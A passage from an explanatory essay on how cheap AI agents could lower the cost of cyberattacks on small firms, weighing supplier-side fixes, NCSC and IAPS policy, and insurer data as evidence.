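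The surveyors should have fixed their passwords years ago. But this argument only covers the weak firms that criminals chose to attack, and criminals left many other weak firms alone. If Herley is right, those firms escaped because attacking them wouldn't have been profitable or because the attackers had better targets. Cheap agents could make those attacks profitable and let attackers pursue lesser targets as well as the better ones.

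The sceptics' better argument is that skilled labour may never have been the main obstacle. If criminals are held back mostly by the work of getting access, negotiating and moving money, then cheaper lateral movement helps them only a little. In the illustrative figures, a reliable expert and an unreliable agent cost about the same per success. The sceptics could therefore be right for a while even if AISI's finding is correct, but probably not once agents can do the rest of the work.

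### Moving the burden to suppliers

A small firm can't fix flaws in the software it buys. IAPS therefore wants software makers to prevent flaws during development, because one fix by the maker can protect thousands of customers without any action on their part. techUK reports that the NCSC also sees this as the long-term answer, through technology that rules out whole classes of vulnerability and limits the damage from those that remain. Horne blames "technology providers failing to invest in security by design and default", as well as organisations that keep outdated systems running to save money.

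Herley gives an example of how an operating system maker can change the economics of attack for everyone. Address space layout randomisation puts a program's contents in unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker can't count on one exploit working unchanged on every machine. This makes attacks harder to scale. Similarly, a firewall maker could keep the administration page off the internet until the customer turns on multi-factor authentication. If FortiGate firewalls had worked this way, the attacker would have found far fewer victims, including among firms that had never read any security advice.

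According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*, Horne thinks AI-assisted discovery of flaws could be beneficial in the longer term if suppliers use it. IAPS suggests that the US government require secure development from its contractors, so that suppliers have a commercial reason to invest in it.

Others could also take over some of the monitoring. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a British programme to build AI agents that detect, analyse and respond to attacks. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* adds that the programme will run for five years, and that the NCSC will provide the platform and data while companies build the tools. If the programme reached small firms, the surveyors might get protection they could never justify buying. Large companies are also taking on some responsibility. More than 230 businesses have signed a government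 pledge that lets them refer smaller suppliers for free certification.

None of this will help much in the next year or two. Old products stay in use long after makers release better ones, and no software company can remove the setup note from the surveyors' shared folder. Relying on suppliers also concentrates the risk in a few companies. The surveyors still have to decide what to do in the meantime. The NCSC and IAPS both want safer products, but they ask organisations to keep fixing their own systems until those products arrive.

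### Evidence that would separate the views

These conclusions lead to different expectations about who gets attacked and how.

| Conclusion | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The same basics, more urgently | Attacks increase, but firms with the basic controls still have far fewer incidents than others |
| A higher and faster standard | Incidents also increase at certified firms, often through flaws that have no patch or are less than 14 days old |
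| Little change | The number, size and type of victims follow earlier trends, even after capable open-weight agents become common |
| A shift to suppliers | Incidents fall sharply when a maker changes a product, even among customers with poor habits |

Public counts of attacks are not enough to answer this question. ITPro reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in its last review year and helped with 337 of them. A rise in that total could mean more attacks or more reporting by victims. IAPS wants the US to set up a Bureau of Cyber Statistics that would also track the effects of AI, but even good national totals would need to be broken down by firm size and by the controls each firm had in place.

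Insurers are better placed to test the conclusions. They know roughly how big each client is, when it made a claim and often whether it was certified. The UK government's open letter mentions free cyber insurance for small organisations that obtain Cyber Essentials, so insurers should have claims from firms about the size of the surveyors' office. To compare these firms with uncertified ones, insurers would have to allow for selection. If claims at certified firms rose, they would also need to know which weakness let the attacker in, because that helps show whether the firm neglected the basics (a missed update) or the basics weren't enough (a zero-day).

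If the break-even value has fallen, criminals should also start to attack smaller firms and accept smaller ransoms. An insurer could see this without knowing whether an AI agent had carried out any particular attack, but it would have to rule out other explanations. For example, criminals might turn to smaller firms because large ones had improved their defences.
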